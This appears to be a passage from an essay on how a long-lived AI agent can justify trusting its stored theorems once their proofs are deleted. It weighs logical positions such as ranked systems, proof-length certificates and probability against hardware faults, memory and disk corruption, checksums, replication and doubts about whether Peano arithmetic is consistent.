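The difficulty remains even with a time limit. For any number of steps S, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that does not halt within S steps if A is accurate. People who trust A can give a short proof of this, but A must answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost S steps. If S is 10¹²⁰, about the number of operations the observable universe could have performed so far, no physical system could run for that many steps.

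They also prove a version for systems that give probabilities. If such a system always finishes and its probabilities are accurate to within 0.25, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99, but the system never gives an answer about it. The theorem requires the probabilities to be accurate for each program separately, whereas calibration usually means being right on average over many predictions. It therefore does not rule out an agent like Christiano's, whose estimates are good overall but sometimes badly wrong about a particular program.

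## Where the positions part

Suppose an agent will run for ten years and has a list of a million theorems without their proofs. Each record takes up 1,000 bytes and includes a level tag or a proof length if a position needs one. The table shows what the agent may do with a record of φ.

| Position | Use of the record | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked systems | Infer φ if a weaker system proved it | The stronger system is sound | Successors can use fewer records |
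| T+N, with N beyond any physical run | Infer φ if its tag is below the agent's level | T is sound and N is large enough | A tag on every record |
| Proof-length certificates | Infer φ if the deleted proof was short enough | T is sound | A certificate at least about as long as the longest deleted proof |
| Changed rule for action | Act on φ without inferring it | T is sound | The agent can't conclude that the action is safe |
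| Self-verifying system | Infer φ for numbers up to a huge limit | The weaker axioms are sound | No proof that every number has a next one |
| Probability | Act if φ is likely enough | Past reliability is a guide to this record | No guarantee on any given day |
| Verified code | Use φ as a premise | T is sound and the hardware works | No move to stronger axioms |
| No self-proof | Rely on φ as people rely on memory | The agent's judgement is good | Tests miss rare failures |

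Most of these positions allow a ten-year agent to open valve 3 based on its list. They differ mainly on whether the agent can justify doing so.

### The price of keeping the proofs

An agent that keeps its proofs can recheck them and needs none of these arrangements. Lean's library Mathlib gives a rough idea of the storage required. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* listed 220,675 theorems and 107,386 definitions in June 2026. The Mathlib export in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* has 112 million lines and takes up 5.9 gigabytes, or about 27 kilobytes per theorem with the definitions included.

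At that rate, a million theorems would fill 27 gigabytes with their proofs and one gigabyte without them. The official kernel would need about two and a half hours of processor time to check them all, and the fastest checker would need less than five minutes. These figures are slightly too high, because the theorem count is a few months older than the file. If the plant's theorems are like Mathlib's, the space saved by deleting the proofs was not worth losing them.

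Rederiving the proofs takes more computation than checking them. People write most Mathlib proofs as short scripts, from which Lean works out the full proofs. According to 2023 slides from Lean, a complete rebuild of Mathlib took 21 minutes on a 32-thread processor, and the kernel did only about 4 per cent of the work. Rebuilding from scripts is thus roughly 25 times as much work as checking. An agent without the scripts has to search for each proof again, which could take far longer.

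Some proofs take a lot of computation even to check. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) proves in Lean that 23 multiplications are necessary and sufficient to multiply two 3 × 3 matrices in arithmetic with only 0 and 1. The computation took about 478,000 hours of virtual processor time, equivalent to roughly 43,000 Mathlib rebuilds or 54 years on one virtual processor. An agent running for ten years on one virtual processor could not repeat the computation, so it would have to rely on the record even if it kept the proof.

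Spot checks are a compromise. The project re-evaluated about 1 per cent of its batches by a different method. A random sample of that size would have had about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one wrong batch if there had been 300, but only a 1 per cent chance if there had been one.

### Is a bound beyond any physical run as good as no bound?

Ten years contain about 6 × 10⁵¹ Planck times, so N = 10⁵² gives this agent more levels than it can use. The agent also knows when it will shut down, so its designer can give every goal a deadline and avoid the procrastination paradox.

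The agent would gain very little from removing the bound, since Herreshoff's endless chain does not provide reflective trust either. The bound's scope matters more than its size. The system U failed despite a limit of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols, because its axiom covered U's own proofs.

A theorem could settle the question for agents with a known lifetime if it showed that, for any goal decided within that lifetime, an agent in T+N can approve every plan that an agent on an endless chain of true theories built from T can approve. The question would be settled the other way by one counterexample, such as a safe week-long plan for the valves that only the second agent could approve.

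For agents that use certificates, the answer depends on the open question of whether a certificate for proofs of n symbols can fit into n symbols.

### Must an agent treat its own records like a stranger's?

Damage makes a file unreliable no matter who wrote it, and T gives the agent at most □φ whether the record is its own or someone else's. With its own records, the agent has the advantage of being able to read the code that produced them, but it has to be sure that the code it reads is the code that ran.

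The matrix project shows how this can go wrong. Its proof uses compiled checking programs that Lean finds by name, without testing whether they match the current definitions. In an experiment, the researchers compiled a toy checker from an earlier version of its definition, and Lean then accepted a proof of "false". An agent could make a similar mistake if it upgraded its checker, verified the new source code, and trusted the old version's entries on that basis.

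The same proof checker may also be less reliable on the agent's own processor than on a stranger's. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) reports that Facebook found hundreds of processors that gave wrong results without any error message. These errors were repeatable, so an agent with such a processor might recheck a false proof and accept it again.

These examples suggest sorting records by which program made them, on which machine and in which system, regardless of who owns them. Level tags fit this approach because a correct tag means the same thing on anyone's record. The assumption that one is sane doesn't fit it, because that assumption doesn't apply to the stranger.

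Two machines with the same checker could test the practical side by exchanging lists and rechecking every entry. If an agent's own entries were wrong as often as the other machine's, the agent should not trust entries more just because they are its own. To settle the logical side, someone would have to find a consistent system that can accept lemmas from any prover equal to itself, or prove that every reasonable version of this requirement leads to a contradiction.

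### Is proof the right standard for belief?

An agent that acts only on proofs still needs working hardware to recognise a proof. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues estimated in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) that about one in 1,000 chips in Google's data centres can silently corrupt results. The faulty processors they tested had a median rate of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours, or about one every seven weeks.

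If we treat this median as an average, a one-minute check on a randomly chosen chip has about a 1 in 70 million chance of producing a wrong output. For a computation as large as the matrix project's, the chance is about 1 in 250, assuming that each chip runs 100 virtual processors. Many such errors would make a valid check fail rather than make an invalid one succeed. The matrix theorem also has a second formal proof, in which the kernel evaluates every check. Still, in each case the agent ends up with a high probability, even though it demanded a proof.

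Proofs have an advantage when the agent combines many results. If it derives a conclusion from 1,000 records that each have probability 0.9999, the laws of probability guarantee only that the conclusion has probability at least 0.9, which is much too low for opening the valve. If T is sound, a conclusion derived from 1,000 theorems is as certain as one derived from a single theorem. It therefore seems right for the agent to require a proof before adding a theorem to the list, and to use probability when deciding whether to act on it.

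A million records are enough to test whether an agent's probabilities are reliable enough for this role. The testers would plant false entries without telling the agent how many, then ask it for the probability that each entry is true. About 1 in 10,000 of the entries it rated at 0.9999 should be false. Repeated failures, even by agents with long experience, would favour proof. The case for probability would be stronger if someone found a heuristic estimator with all the properties that Christiano, Neyman and Xu want.

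### Does doubt about the logic matter when doubt about the hardware is larger?

One flipped bit can turn "opening valve 3 is safe" into "opening valve 2 is safe", because the standard codes for the digits 3 and 2 differ by one bit. The chance of such a change is easy to overestimate. *DRAM Errors in the Wild*, a study of Google's servers from 2006 to 2008, found at least 25,000 memory errors per billion hours for each megabit. At that rate, more than 17,000 errors would occur in the agent's one-gigabyte list over ten years.

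About 8 per cent of memory modules had any correctable errors in a given year, and the worst fifth of those produced over 94 per cent of the total. In *Memory Errors in Modern Systems*, Sridharan, DeBardeleben and colleagues recommend counting faults, the underlying defects, rather than errors, because one broken cell can cause thousands of errors. Of the two supercomputers they studied, Hopper logged about four times as many errors as Cielo but had fewer faults per chip.

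Beigi, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Corrigendum to: A Systematic Study of DDR4 DRAM Faults in the Field*, report 72 faults per billion hours for each chip from one supplier and 96 for each chip from another. If the list is stored across 18 such chips, the chance of at least one fault in ten years is 11 to 14 per cent. About 77 per cent of the faults affect a single bit.

Servers store extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair damage. A common code repairs one wrong bit in a group and detects two. When the hardware detects damage it can't repair, the machine normally stops, so the agent does not read a false record. Such damage affected 1.3 per cent of Google's machines each year and, according to *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019), 0.03 per cent of Facebook's servers each month.

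This code can miss damage to three or more bits. Sridharan and colleagues found between 0.2 and 21.7 such faults per billion hours for each chip, depending on the supplier. For 18 chips over ten years, the chance of at least one such fault is between 0.03 and 3.4 per cent. The chance that a fault alters one of the million records is lower, because the list fills only part of the chips. A stronger code called chipkill can repair any damage confined to one chip.

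Disks have similar problems. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) summarises a six-month test in which CERN, the particle physics laboratory, wrote about 97 petabytes and found 128 megabytes corrupted. That averages more than one bad byte per gigabyte, but the damage was concentrated in 500 errors. At that rate, each time the agent writes out its list, the chance of an error is only about 1 in 200,000, though an error of average size would ruin about 250 records.

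#### Guarding the records

A checksum is a short number computed from a record's contents. The agent stores it with the record, then computes it again when reading the record and checks that the two match. With a good 256-bit checksum, random damage has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of going unnoticed, and a million checksums take up 32 megabytes.

The agent should also scan its whole list regularly. In a study of 1.53 million disks, the storage company NetApp found over 400,000 checksum mismatches. The disk controllers had missed 30,000 of these, and only routine scans found them.

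A program that can rewrite a record can also write a matching checksum. To prevent undetected changes, the checker can sign each record with a secret key that no other program can read. But neither a checksum nor a signature catches a false theorem that the checker accepted because of a faulty processor. To catch that error, the agent has to check the proof on another machine before deleting the proof.

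Copies allow the agent to replace damaged records. Suppose it keeps three copies on separate machines and scans them every month. If each copy has a 3.4 per cent chance of damage per decade, the chance that all three are damaged in the same month at some point in ten years is about 3 in a billion. This assumes that the faults are independent, which they would not be if all three machines shared a bug.

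#### The chance that PA is inconsistent

No field study can measure the chance that Peano arithmetic (PA) is inconsistent. Chow reports that the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky said in 2010 that he seriously suspected someone might find an inconsistency in PA. Chow (2011), in *Fwd: invitation to comment*, quotes a message in which Voevodsky called the inconsistency of PA and of ZFC "open and very interesting problems". Chow compared this view to treating the infinity of whole numbers like an inaccessible cardinal.

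In *Regarding consistency of PA*, Friedman reports that the logician Angus MacIntyre also called PA's consistency a legitimate open problem. Friedman outlined the standard proof, which starts from the truth of PA's axioms, and invited subscribers to explain why they still considered the problem open.

Most logicians seem much less worried. According to *Voevodsky: "The consistency of PA is an open problem"* (2011), most find Gentzen's consistency proof convincing. In *Voevodsky corr051711*, a contributor to the same mailing list as Friedman thought it "perverse" to give PA's theorems a special status while allowing that PA might be inconsistent. They had almost no objection to such doubts about set theory.

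The closest thing to a numerical estimate of the risk of inconsistency is a bet. *Con(Z) vs Con(ZF), nine years before Intrade.com* reports its author's 1992 offer to pay $100 if no one had found ZF inconsistent by September 2012, in return for $10,000 if someone had. For Z, a weaker set theory, the odds were 1,000 to 1. The bets break even if the probability of someone finding an inconsistency is about 1 per cent for ZF and 0.1 per cent for Z. PA is at least as safe as Z, because any contradiction in PA would also give one in Z. But these are one person's odds, and they concern whether anyone would find a contradiction within 20 years, not whether one exists.

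#### Which doubt matters

For a list with no checksums or copies, damage to a record may well be more likely than an inconsistency in PA. With both safeguards, an inconsistency becomes more likely than damage for anyone who gives PA even a one-in-a-million chance of being inconsistent. Copying and rechecking cannot reduce that chance, because a fault in the logic affects every copy and every correct checker. Rederiving the theorems from the same axioms would not help either.

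For the same reason, doubt about PA is no reason to trust a stored theorem less than a new one. Such doubt matters more when the designer chooses T, and an agent that uses Lean's logic assumes far more than PA. If someone found a contradiction in T, an agent that had kept its proofs could work out which theorems depended on the faulty axiom and keep the others. An agent with only a list of theorems would have to doubt all of its million records, unless each one named the axioms behind it.

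A long audit could show which doubt matters more in practice. Auditors would store proofs of a million theorems, recheck them every year on different machines with different checkers, and trace each failure to the record, the code or the logic. This would measure how often the record and the code fail. A contradiction in PA would show that the logic had failed, but no number of years without one could prove that PA is consistent.
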